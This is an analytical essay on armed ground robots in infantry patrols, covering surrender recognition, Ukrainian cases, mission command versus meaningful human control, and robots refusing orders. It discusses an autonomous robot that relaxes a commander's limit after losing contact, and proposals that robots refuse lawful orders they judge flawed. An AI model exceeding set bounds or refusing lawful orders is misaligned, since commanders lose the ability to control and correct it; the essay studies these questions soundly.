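The armed robot sees its own side's soldiers more often than anyone else. Suppose it works with eight soldiers, classifies each of them once a second, and mistakes a soldier for an enemy 0.1 per cent of the time. In an hour it makes 28,800 classifications, of which about 29 are these mistakes. The mistakes would probably come in runs, for example while a soldier crawls through smoke with his helmet off, so there might be only two or three episodes, but at ten metres one is enough to kill someone.

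An electronic tag or a reflective patch on each soldier would reduce the danger of the robot shooting soldiers on its own side. The robot could be programmed not to fire towards any tag or patch, but it should not treat a missing one as a sign of an enemy, because mud covers patches and batteries run down. A radio tag also gives off a signal that the enemy might trace.

Commanders can also keep people out of the robot's line of fire. A Ukrainian reconnaissance battalion uses ground robots to clear settlements, both on their own and in groups with soldiers. *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes one such operation towards Huliaipole, in which the soldiers were behind the robot. That works on a street with a clear front and rear, but soldiers searching houses come out ahead of the robot, sometimes through doors it has no basis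 to predict they will use.

A robot can also endanger people without misidentifying them. The US Army sent three armed SWORDS robots to Iraq in 2007 and apparently never used them in action. Sharkey reports that, according to one official, this was because a gun had started to move when it should not have.

### What counts as surrender

A person can become hors de combat in seconds by clearly expressing surrender. Recognised ways to do so include laying down weapons and raising one's hands, showing a white flag, and calling out. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also protects people whom the attacker *should* recognise as having surrendered, even if the attacker fails to. An army therefore cannot excuse a killing just by saying that its robot failed to detect raised hands.

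Sparrow argued that recognising surrender would be harder for a machine than identifying a soldier, because the machine has to perceive what the soldier is doing. The signals also vary. A tank crew, for example, typically surrenders by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. Since the two sides may not share the same conventions, Sparrow thought that recognising surrender means recognising three intentions. The person surrendering intends to stop fighting and submit to enemy control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. If the person sincerely means to stop, giving the signal is itself the act of surrender, much as saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising.

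*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a machine does not have to read minds to recognise surrender. The law puts the burden of signalling surrender on the person surrendering, so nobody has to guess an enemy's wishes. The standard gestures, such as putting a rifle on the ground and raising both hands, also make a person less able to do harm. According to the paper, machines can reliably recognise these gestures, and some existing autonomous platforms already do.

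That answers Sparrow's objection when a soldier walks into the open and raises his hands. But soldiers in Ukraine often have a reason to surrender less visibly. Lieutenant Colonel Petro Horbatenko, chief of staff of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, told NV that Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering (*Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*, 2026). Such a soldier may keep low, run or hold on to his rifle until the last moment, and software that looks only for the standard surrender pose could mistake him for an attacker.

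### False surrenders

Feigning surrender to gain an advantage is perfidy, which the law forbids because it teaches the other side to ignore real surrenders. Suppose two gunmen raise their hands whenever the patrol's robot comes near and pick up their rifles when it leaves. If they start shooting while the robot is still there, its software can easily classify them as hostile. Sparrow describes a harder case, in which the same men raise their hands again. A robot that always holds fire at raised hands is easy to neutralise, but one that has learned to disregard raised hands may kill the two men when they are really surrendering.

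A robot with no soldiers nearby cannot take anyone into custody. Sparrow suggests that people who surrender to it can rejoin the fight without cheating if nobody comes to collect them within a reasonable time. Some writers hold that no one can surrender to a force that cannot take prisoners. Sparrow replies that, if this were true, armies could not ethically send such weapons to roam for long periods, because people who encountered them would have no way to give up.

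A patrol's robot can accept a surrender on less evidence than a soldier would need, because if it holds fire and the surrender is false, the army may lose a machine rather than a person. This advantage disappears if a soldier acts on the robot's report of a surrender by leaving cover to search the man. After such a report, the soldier should stay behind cover and order the man to walk towards the patrol.

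### Agreed signals and narrower targets

Sparrow considered several ways around the problem. The robot could ask a person before every attack, but only while the communications link was up. It could instead attack only people who are shooting, but the enemy would soon learn to stop shooting whenever the robot was near, which Sparrow notes is legitimate and not perfidy. He thought this rule would seriously reduce the robot's military value, since it could not attack an enemy who was moving or lying in wait. The loss is smaller for a patrol that mainly wants people to stop shooting at it.

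Another proposal is a surrender beacon, a device that sends an internationally agreed signal. Tanks and ships could carry one, but Sparrow thought it wildly implausible that militias would equip all their members. Robots would also still have to interpret gestures unless the beacon became the only valid way to surrender to them, in which case a soldier with a broken beacon could raise his hands and still be a target.

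Ukraine has a less demanding convention. Its "I Want to Live" programme uses drones to help Russian soldiers surrender, and 404 Media reports that the armed forces released video instructions. The instructions add to the existing ways of surrendering, so a soldier who has never seen the video can still raise his hands. These methods work because someone is watching through the drone's camera.

The time between a weapon's launch and its attack also matters. Sparrow compares a weapon on a "tight leash", which strikes soon after a person has checked the targets, with one on a "long leash", which may search for hours. A commander might accept a long-leash weapon if it would rarely attack soldiers who have surrendered. For example, if 1 in 50 of the soldiers a robot meets has surrendered, and its software misses 1 surrender in 10, it will attack a surrendered soldier in about 1 of 500 encounters.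 Sparrow objects that the commander may owe each person whose life is at stake a duty to take precautions, and nobody has checked whether the particular soldier being attacked has surrendered.

### Surrenders to machines in Ukraine

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in Kharkiv region had surrendered to its robots. A first-person-view drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines had exploded at the entrance to a dugout. As a second robot approached, two survivors held up a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender". The soldiers then followed a small reconnaissance drone that the operators used to guide them, and lay face down, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*. Infantry then secured the position.

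An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) seems to tell the same story, but with 17 prisoners, a rocket and a broadcast message to surrender or die. The smaller number is more likely because it comes from the operators, and the unit's deputy commander later told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to its ground robots (*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, The Jerusalem Post). Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) explains that President Zelensky's widely shared April 2026 video about a surrender to robots also concerned the July event, so the video does not add another case.

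In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered near Lyman to a Droid TW-7.62, a robot armed with a machine gun. In the maker's video, they approach one at a time, take off their equipment and lie down. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) calls the robot autonomous, and its software can detect, lock on to and track targets. But Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* calls it remotely operated, and the Lowy Institute calls it remotely piloted. Most likely, software helped to find the men and a person recognised that they were surrendering.

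Near Huliaipole, Russian soldiers heard a machine gun and surrendered without knowing they were facing a robot. The soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) reported another case, in which Ukrainian special forces used an armed robot to carry a prisoner from the front to other troops.

Flying drones account for many more surrenders. Ukraine's defence minister said that over 100 Russian soldiers surrendered to drone units in the winter of 2026 (Khomenko, *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter*, 2026). Operators kept the men in view and led them towards Ukrainian lines until troops could take custody. In a video from March, a drone's loudspeaker broadcast instructions for soldiers to raise their hands and follow the drone (Charter 97, *Drones And Robots Are Taking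 Russians Captive En Masse*, 2026).

The largest number, and the one that needs the most care, comes from *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026). It reports Ukraine's claim that an autumn offensive, in which it dropped robots behind Russian lines, led to the capture of more than 250 soldiers. Horbatenko said the Russians surrendered because they were surrounded and had run out of food and water, and that whole units came out with their officers. The robots may have helped to cut them off, but the soldiers surrendered mainly because they were encircled.

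These cases show that frightened soldiers will surrender to a machine and that operators can bring them in safely. They provide little evidence about whether software could recognise a surrender, because people were watching the screens. The reports also leave out failures. If an operator shoots a man who is trying to surrender, the man does not become a prisoner and the unit has no reason to publish the video. We therefore cannot calculate a success rate from 100 successes, because we do not know the number of attempts.

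One Ukrainian maker of combat robots admitted that it had not expected soldiers to surrender to its machines, according to Charter 97's *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* (2026). If a soldier surrenders by holding up a cardboard sign, an operator can easily read it, but software trained on raised hands and white flags might detect only a man holding a flat object.

### The wounded man with a rifle

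A patrol finds a man sitting against a wall with blood on his trousers and a rifle across his knees. His wound puts him hors de combat only if it leaves him unable to defend himself. If he is still fighting, the soldiers may shoot him. A weapon detector would detect the rifle in either case, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

An attacker's legal duties also depend on what they can find out. Under the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, a tribunal judges a soldier on the information reasonably available at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* infers that infantry clearing a trench, who can see and hear the wounded, must spare people whom a helicopter crew could not be expected to recognise as helpless.

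On this argument, a ground robot should meet the infantry's standard, since it may be five metres from the man and carry a good camera and a microphone. But its sensors may record the blood and the stillness without its software being able to interpret them. The law is unsettled on whether such information counts as "available". If it does not count, an army could lower its obligations by buying worse software. That is a good reason to judge the robot by what its sensors could show a competent person.

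The robot can also collect more evidence at less risk than a soldier. It can drive closer and tell the man through a loudspeaker to push the rifle away. If he does, that nearly settles whether he may be attacked. If he doesn't move, he may be unconscious, so the software must not treat silence as refusal. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also describes a limit that designers can apply when the robot cannot tell whether he is incapacitated. Under this limit, a weapon attacks only people who are clearly not incapacitated. The robot would then fire only if he raised the rifle, and the soldiers would stay behind cover until someone had taken it from him.

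### Doing as well as a soldier

Soldiers also shoot civilians, miss surrenders and kill the wounded. Defenders of autonomous weapons therefore apply a version of Arkin's benchmark, under which a machine need only match soldiers in the same conditions. They argue that if it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, holding it to a higher standard leads to more deaths. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that the law regulates how people use weapons and does not require that a weapon never hit the wrong person. For example, a commander can keep a weapon whose software confuses tanks with bulldozers away from building sites.

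Sparrow separates three standards for recognising surrender that are easily confused in this argument. A robot could be required to do as well as soldiers actually do, including the careless ones. It could be required to do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. Or it could be required to come close to perfection, on the ground that a surrendered soldier has a right never to be attacked and that there is no obvious upper limit on how well machines can recognise surrender. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers in general miss 10 per cent of surrenders, careful soldiers miss 2 per cent and the robot misses 5 per cent. Replacing soldiers with robots would then halve these mistakes, but the robots would still do worse than the army already has a right to expect of its soldiers. Sparrow left the choice open. The second standard is the easiest to defend, because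 an enemy who surrenders should not be owed less care when the other side sends a machine.

Neither side has enough data to settle whether machines meet any of these standards. Published error rates from combat are scarce for both soldiers and software, and the figures that exist mostly measure something else. WARBENCH scored language models on written scenarios, which supply facts that a robot would have to see. In 2015, Sparrow judged that even the best systems could not achieve dependable recognition from a moving vehicle. That judgement is too old to count against today's software, and the detection and tracking on Ukrainian robots suggest that part of it no longer holds. However, a system can track a man perfectly and still fail to detect that he has stopped fighting.

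A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same footage and the same few seconds to decide, and count wrongful attacks and missed threats separately. It would also let the soldiers shout a challenge, ask a comrade or wait, as they do in practice, because much of a careful soldier's advantage may come from not deciding on a single look. Soldiers face the same base rates as software, so a rifleman who fired whenever a man looked 95 per cent like a fighter would also kill mostly civilians in the village.

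## How a commander directs a robot

Even a robot that could perfectly tell fighters from villagers would need someone to give it a task. On the patrol, that person is the sergeant, who can either have an operator direct the robot move by move or set a goal and let the software work out how to reach it. Armies face the same choice with human subordinates, and some researchers want to apply the military's usual approach to robots.

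### Command, control and mission command

Command and control mean different things, though soldiers usually say them as one phrase. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from Australian doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and lead. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do, and it concerns how they carry out orders. The sergeant exercises command by deciding that the patrol will search the east side of the village first, and answering for that decision. An operator who turns the robot's gun ten degrees to the left is exercising control.

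In mission command, the leader sets the intent and limits and leaves the execution to subordinates. It began in the Prussian army about 150 years ago, and NATO now treats it as its overarching philosophy of command, although member armies practise it differently. It appeals to armies mainly because detailed plans tend to fail on contact with the enemy. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

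The patrol can illustrate its main principles:

- **Commander's intent** is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The sergeant might say, "We're searching so that the families here are safe tonight. Work outwards from the well. By dusk I want every house checked."
- **Mission orders** give the result to achieve and leave out how to achieve it, as in "keep enemy vehicles off the east road".
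- **Disciplined initiative** is the duty to act without new orders when circumstances change, while staying within the intent. If the footbridge is down, a corporal looks for another way across.
- **Risk acceptance** means weighing the dangers of acting and of waiting, and then acting decisively.
- **Shared understanding** means that everyone knows what problem they are trying to solve.
- **Mutual trust** is confidence in both directions. The sergeant expects the corporal to act sensibly, and the corporal expects the sergeant to stand by an honest mistake.

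### Which principles a machine can follow

In 2020, Robert Bunker assessed these principles for armed robots in a paper for the Association of the United States Army. Hepworth and colleagues revised the assessment:

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
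| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The answer for trust is still "no" because a robot cannot trust the sergeant. The sergeant can still have confidence in the robot based on its record, and Hepworth and colleagues think this may be enough for limited tasks.

The new answer of "yes" on shared understanding is harder to accept. The paper argues that a machine can have a working model of the mission, its goals and its limits. But it also reports that researchers measure only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has defined what it would mean for a machine to understand. The sergeant therefore has no test for whether the robot has understood an order. Having the robot repeat the order back helps, but the robot could repeat every word and still apply one of them wrongly.

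The "yes" for risk acceptance combines two separate tasks, calculating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Software can calculate that a casualty has a 1 in 10 chance of dying on a certain route, but somebody still has to decide whether the route is worth that chance.

### A wounded soldier and a fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues based their revision partly on recent advances in AI and partly on a fictional mission. In that mission, a soldier is unconscious after an attack and needs surgery. Enemy air defences prevent aircraft from reaching the soldier, so the commander verbally orders a ground robot to carry out the evacuation.

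The robot proposes three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily see it. The second follows a tree-covered track that often has debris on it. The third is well hidden but so steep and slow that the robot might run out of energy. The commander chooses the second and tells the robot to put concealment ahead of speed. The robot must report at once if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time, it must notify the commander "with a recommendation".

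The track is dry and the robot raises dust, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey. The increase is within its limit, and the robot informs the commander. Then it reaches a fallen tree. The way round would add 7 per cent, so it sends a message, but the message does not get through. The robot takes the detour without waiting. Partway round, contact returns and the commander approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons alive.

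The case for initiative is strong, because a robot that waited beside the tree might have let the soldier die. But Hepworth and colleagues define their concept as a machine acting *within* the bounds of the commander's intent, and this robot relaxed one of those bounds when it lost contact. The 5 per cent might have been a rough guess that the commander would have been willing to raise. Or it might have reflected something the robot had not been told, such as a planned artillery strike near the detour. The order is also ambiguous, because "notify me" could mean "tell me" or "ask me".

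The story illustrates the concept but doesn't test it, because its writers also decided that the detour would be clear and the casualty stable. The robot in it is also unarmed. Suppose the patrol's armed robot had orders to protect the soldiers and never to fire towards the clinic. If it lost contact and set aside the second order to carry out the first, it might kill patients. A commander who wants a robot to take initiative has to say which limits are preferences and which it must never exceed.

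### The case against constant supervision

Hepworth and colleagues offer their concept as a replacement for meaningful human control, the requirement that a person understand, direct and be able to intervene in a weapon's use of force. There is no agreed definition, but they list four elements that recur in the literature:

1. Operators have enough training and information to make sound decisions.
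2. They can intervene, and have time to do so.
3. Designers have tested the system and made it predictable.
4. Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to disposal.

They interpret this as direct oversight by an operator who can step in, and argue that it suits only machines with little autonomy. An enemy can jam the link that supervision depends on, and having to keep it open gives the enemy more to attack. Waiting for a person also loses the speed that made the machine attractive. They also find it paradoxical to field an autonomous system and then restrict it to what a supervisor can follow, which is not how armies supervise junior officers.

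Meaningful human command is a proposed alternative in which a robot acts within its commander's intent without constant supervision. The commander decides what the mission is for and how much risk to take, and the robot decides how to carry out the mission. The army must first certify the robot for the task and give commanders realistic training with it. This approach also requires more autonomy, because a robot with only a few possible actions cannot turn a general purpose into a plan.

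The argument about links is the strongest for the patrol because its radio keeps dropping out. The argument about speed is weaker. A ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, but on a village street, waiting a few more seconds may reveal that a man is carrying a crutch rather than a weapon. Speed matters much more when someone is already shooting at the patrol than when the robot is still identifying a person.

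### Orders written in advance

Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" three years earlier for a more restrictive arrangement. She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. In an advance *control* directive, a commander would authorise a machine's future actions before losing contact with it.

A team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would first work through many possible situations. They would slow down fast events, such as a cyberattack, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so that people could follow each decision. The resulting directive would describe the machine and the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, the legal limits, who is responsible for what, and what the machine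 must record. Devitt argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons ought to have such a directive, but she does not argue that their use is justified. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

The two versions would treat the fallen tree differently. Devitt's machine cannot deviate from its authorised actions, so it could take the detour only if its directive covered a blocked track without enemy contact. This makes the machine more predictable but departs from mission command, because the directive spells out many options and decision paths in detail, like the kind of plan that failed at Goose Green.

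Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives have not improved the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and people struggle to foresee the choices they will face. She replies that, unlike a patient, a machine can be restricted to functions that people can plan for. This works better in a mine than in a village, where events are harder to predict. The analogy also has a moral weakness, since a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander who signs a directive mostly accepts risks on behalf of other people.

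### What defenders of control would answer

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at the Dutch research organisation TNO, offers an answer to the argument about jamming, although they wrote before Hepworth and colleagues. In their account, people make all the moral decisions, and a machine may carry out a decision that people have already made, so control is not the same as watching a screen.

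They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it happens. Prior control allows time to think but relies on a forecast, while real-time control uses current information but may leave no time to think. They recommend settling as much as possible beforehand and leaving room for late adjustments. For example, before a surveillance drone takes off, an officer could forbid it to fly low over civilians, and the drone would follow that rule with or without a communications link. In another of their designs, the machine only recognises that a situation raises a moral question and passes it to a person, so the design fails if the link is lost.

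An army could also restrict a robot's autonomy by place. The naval gun Goalkeeper can fire by itself at incoming missiles, but crews use that mode only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and debris does less harm. Similarly, an army might allow armed ground robots on open battlefields and ban them from towns.

Much of the disagreement with Hepworth and colleagues is therefore about terminology, since both sides accept orders given in advance. They still differ over what a machine may do in situations those orders don't cover. At the fallen tree, the robot weighed the casualty's time against the danger of detection, and van Diggelen and colleagues count any decision that affects human values as a moral one. They could say that the commander should have left that decision to a human by adding, "If you can't reach me, you may go up to 15 per cent."

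Their line is hard to draw, though. A torpedo heading for a chosen ship clearly carries out a human decision. The case is less clear for a mine triggered by a certain engine sound, and even less clear for a boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They admit that the boundary depends on expert judgement. And if every choice that affects someone's safety is a moral decision, a robot makes moral decisions whenever it drives past villagers.

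Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual-reality mission in which an explosion had hit a block of flats. An unarmed, dog-shaped robot searched with them, and the mission included a lost connection. Several said that control was important but that they did not want to approve many of the robot's actions to get it. They also felt less in control when they did not know what the robot was doing out of sight. The group was small, and feeling in control is different from having it. Still, their reluctance to approve many actions supports prior control. In a later workshop, however, the soldiers pointed out that missions seldom go to plan, which is a problem for any directive fixed in advance.

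The International Committee of the Red Cross is stricter. Devitt reports that it wants autonomous weapons to be supervised effectively, so that people can intervene and deactivate them in time, and wants a ban on those that target people. On this view, an army that expects jamming should not rely on autonomous weapons.

### Tool, soldier, child or dog

How much freedom a commander gives a robot depends partly on how the commander thinks of it. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares several analogies and prefers that of a trained animal.

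A tool does what its user makes it do. That describes the remote-controlled machine gun that guarded a crossroads in Ukraine, because its operator made every decision to fire. It is a poor description of a robot whose software adapts to its surroundings in ways that users cannot fully predict. Wood argues that treating such a system like a hammer is risky and perhaps negligent, since people do not watch a hammer for signs that it is about to do something unexpected.

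Mission command treats the robot more like a subordinate soldier. A soldier fills the gaps in an order with unwritten knowledge, for example that the sergeant would never want a child hurt to save ten minutes. Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's trust has two main parts. Performance trust is the belief that someone is reliable and capable, and moral trust is the belief that they are sincere and ethical. The sergeant relies on both kinds of trust in a corporal. A robot that passes every test earns performance trust, and Wood allows that a robot might even be called ethical, if awkwardly, when it always holds back from unclear targets. But it is unclear how a machine could be sincere.

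Several writers, including Sparrow, have compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child can act independently but lacks the maturity to bear full responsibility for killing. Wood objects that using children in war is so wrong that it distorts the comparison. A lawful weapon must also be more predictable than a terrified child, because the law requires soldiers to be able to direct a weapon's effects. The analogy also gives a commander little practical help, since no commander should use child soldiers at all.

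A trained military dog is usually reliable but sometimes disobeys. Its handler does not know how its brain works but can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Training also shapes how a dog does a task. A hunting retriever told to fetch charges off with little regard for obstacles, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Wood concludes that a robot needs a handler who takes part in its training, sees its mistakes and tries to fool it. In the field, the handler decides whether it is safe to let the robot act and is responsible for the result.

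Wood also lists the limits of the comparison. A fault in networked software can affect many machines at once, whereas a dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. Software makes mistakes because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference rather than fear or excitement, so a handler has to learn different warning signs. Soldiers may also become too attached to a machine that is supposed to be expendable.

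A software update can change a robot's behaviour overnight, so a handler's familiarity with it can go out of date in a way that familiarity with a dog does not. A handler can also notice warning signs only while watching the robot, which jamming may prevent. Wood offers an argument but no trial. An army could run one by letting some operators help train a robot, giving others only the finished machine, and comparing how well each group predicts the robot's mistakes.

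### When software directs the soldiers

All these models put a person in charge. The defence analyst Paul Scharre called such human-machine teams centaurs, after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) predict that many teams will instead be minotaurs, in which a machine is the head and directs the humans who form the body.

They argue that it is easier to replace the people who make decisions than the people who lift and carry, because AI has advanced faster at choosing targets and planning routes than robots have at crossing mud, loading guns or clearing buildings. In Amazon's warehouses, workers already follow software instructions on what to collect and where to find it.

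People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, which is called automation bias. Suppose software recommends which house the patrol should search first, and its first nine recommendations are right. A private who disagrees with the tenth would be overruling a system that also has drone footage and intercepted radio traffic. If overruling it usually gets people killed, its advice is effectively an order. Sparrow and Henschke expect that, as fighting speeds up, armies that let software decide will beat those that do not.

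Sparrow and Henschke find the idea of machines commanding soldiers troubling, but the obvious objections are hard to defend. One, from Immanuel Kant, is that nobody should treat people merely as means, and a machine cannot respect them as anything more. Another is that people subject to arbitrary power are not free, and a machine cannot give reasons in the way that would make its power accountable. But human commanders also send soldiers to die, and soldiers agree to this when they enlist. Sparrow and Henschke still sense something wrong in giving a machine that authority, because it seems to express the idea that machines matter more than people. They add that if machines may not give people orders, it is hard to see how machines could be allowed to kill people.

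In his original argument, Scharre partly answers this by holding that AI still struggles with unexpected situations and moral dilemmas, so a team that keeps human judgement will usually do better than people or machines alone. His model is C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can fire without human help, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Sparrow and Henschke respond that if this person almost never says no, the machine is really in charge. Data on how often operators refuse, and whether they refuse in the right cases, would help settle the point. Scharre does accept the argument about speed. He told 80,000 Hours that facing faster opponents gives people an incentive to speed up their own decisions, but he also warned of a "flash war" that escalates too fast for people to control.

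The war in Ukraine counts against part of the prediction, because humans direct most of the supply and evacuation robots there. Sparrow and Henschke asked which human abilities machines could match, but Ukrainian units replaced soldiers with robots because of the danger from drones. Their argument holds up better for work that robots still do badly, such as clearing a house. The patrol could also be both kinds of team at once, if soldiers direct two robots while software at headquarters selects the villages the soldiers search. Sparrow and Henschke concede that which kind of team it is depends on where one draws the team's boundary.

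Lushenko and Sparrow surveyed future officers about these arrangements in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). According to Hepworth and colleagues, the cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed robots than in teams where machines directed humans. This may partly be because cadets are training to give orders, and privates, who receive orders in both kinds of team, might mind being directed by a machine less.

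Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, had asked more senior officers related questions in October 2023. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, officers at two war colleges each read a randomised scenario about a new AI-enhanced weapon or system and rated their trust in working with it. The scenarios varied nine attributes, including how US forces used the technology, for what purpose and with what oversight. Varying these at random lets researchers estimate how much each one affects trust, which they couldn't do by asking a general question about "AI".

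Attitudes may also change. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko said the research suggested that cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur teams. He also said that senior officers had learned to support technologies they did not trust. Henschke pointed out that whether people trust a system is a separate question from whether it deserves their trust. Civilians' attitudes matter too. Sparrow imagined someone asking a soldier at a checkpoint why they were there, and the soldier answering that a computer had told them to be.

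### Refugees at the crossroads

Suppose the sergeant sends the armed robot to a crossroads 600 metres from the village, with autonomous firing switched on. The order is "Hold the crossroads until relieved." The purpose is to keep enemy vehicles away while the patrol searches. Twenty minutes later, the enemy jams the link. Then about forty refugees approach from the enemy's side, some on foot and some in a trailer behind a tractor.

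"Hold" could mean stopping enemy vehicles or stopping everyone. The models differ over who should have resolved this, and when.

If the robot is a tool, nobody is using it once the link fails, so the natural design is for the gun to lock. The refugees then pass safely, but so does an enemy truck behind them. If the gun instead stays active under a fixed rule, such as firing at any vehicle, the robot shoots at the tractor. The sergeant has to choose between these failures before sending the robot out.

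A good soldier would remember the purpose of the order, wave the refugees through and keep watching for the truck. Under meaningful human command, the robot should do the same. It could tell people through its loudspeaker to keep to one side, and save a report to send when the link returns. But its software would have to infer the sergeant's purpose, and if it inferred that it must stop every vehicle, whatever the harm, its freedom to act on that purpose would make it more dangerous. It therefore needs at least one limit that no purpose can override, such as never firing on people or vehicles it has not identified as hostile, though this would not protect the refugees if its recognition software misidentified them as hostile.

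On the child-soldier model, the sergeant should not have left the robot there alone with a working weapon. It could serve as a lookout, and somebody should fetch it as soon as the link fails.

A commander who treated the robot as a handler treats a dog would ask how it had behaved in training when crowds approached. If its software had mistaken rolled blankets for rocket launchers, the commander would have kept its gun locked, much as a handler muzzles a dog. If it had never met a crowd, the commander would have no basis for confidence in it. Once the communications link fails, the commander can no longer control the robot remotely and has to go to it, which may mean crossing 600 metres of open ground.

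Under both Devitt's directive and the Dutch version of control, the sergeant would decide this in advance. The order could read, "Stop military vehicles. Let civilians through. If you can't tell which they are, warn them and don't fire." If refugees were likely and the robot could not reliably apply that rule, the Dutch approach would rule out autonomous firing at this crossroads. Devitt stresses that a directive should also cover failures to act, so it would need to specify what the robot does if a refugee collapses in front of it.

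The safest arrangement for this robot combines two of the models. The sergeant fixes the rules on firing beforehand, as in a directive, and leaves the robot some initiative over where it stands, whom it warns and what it reports. Firing is decided in advance because a mistaken burst of fire, unlike most mistakes in repositioning, cannot be put right. The drawback is that an enemy truck may sometimes get through.

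The words "until relieved" also cause a problem if the patrol leaves by another road at dusk, because nobody will come to relieve the robot. A soldier would eventually realise that the order no longer served a purpose, but a robot might go on guarding a road that only refugees now use. The order therefore also needs a time at which the gun locks, whether or not anyone has come.

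## Refusing orders and overriding a refusal

Even a clear, current and well-understood order can be one that nobody should carry out. Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, describe the duty to refuse as customary international law, which binds every side in a war.

An order is generally "manifestly" unlawful only if it requires a war crime that a person of ordinary understanding would recognise at once, such as shooting prisoners. A soldier charged over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam argued that he was following orders to clear the village. According to Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation*, a US military court held that this defence fails if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if someone of "ordinary sense and understanding"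 would have known.

Some orders break the law in ways that few privates would notice. A soldier who obeys one often has a defence, partly because most soldiers are not lawyers, but countries differ. Grimal and Pollard contrast the United States with Germany, where an order must also respect human dignity and be of use to the service. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) points out that soldiers may consider only some of the law that binds their government, so a soldier could judge an order lawful even if the government had no legal authority for the operation.

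### What carries over to a robot

Soldiers' duty to refuse unlawful orders both prevents crimes and determines which soldiers share the guilt. For a robot, the duty can only prevent crimes, because no court can punish a robot. A British soldier who disobeys a lawful command risks up to ten years in prison. No such penalty deters a robot from refusing wrongly, so only its design limits how often it refuses.

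Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, ask whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". Here, "refusal" means only that software declines an instruction and gives the reason, which requires neither agency nor nuanced reasoning. Some writers object that disobeying an unlawful order requires both, and that may be true of disobedience as a moral act.

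Grimal and Pollard want robots to refuse more orders than soldiers do. Their robot would also reject a lawful order if it detected a human flaw behind it, such as revenge or self-preservation. This goes too far for the patrol, because nearly every order a sergeant gives under fire is partly about staying alive. The robot would have grounds to refuse just when the soldiers most needed it.

Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, objects to weapons refusing orders at all. A weapon that refuses may stop a person from breaking the law, but it does not enable that person to comply with it, because the outcome no longer depends on what they choose. This is a good argument against a gun that silently locks, but a weaker one against a robot that gives its reason, because a sergeant who ordered an unlawful shot by mistake then has the information needed to give a lawful order.

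### Firing, stopping, acting and reporting

A robot might decline to fire, decline to stop firing, act without an order, or report a comrade's crime. Mistakes in these four acts have different costs:

| Act | Cost if the robot is wrong | Chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to fire | Soldiers lose covering fire and may die | Soldiers can fire their own weapons |
| Declines to stop firing | People die whom the patrol wanted to spare | Soldiers have to disable the robot |
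| Acts without an order | Small for most movements, grave for a shot | Depends on the act |
| Reports a comrade | An innocent soldier faces an investigation | Investigators can check the evidence |

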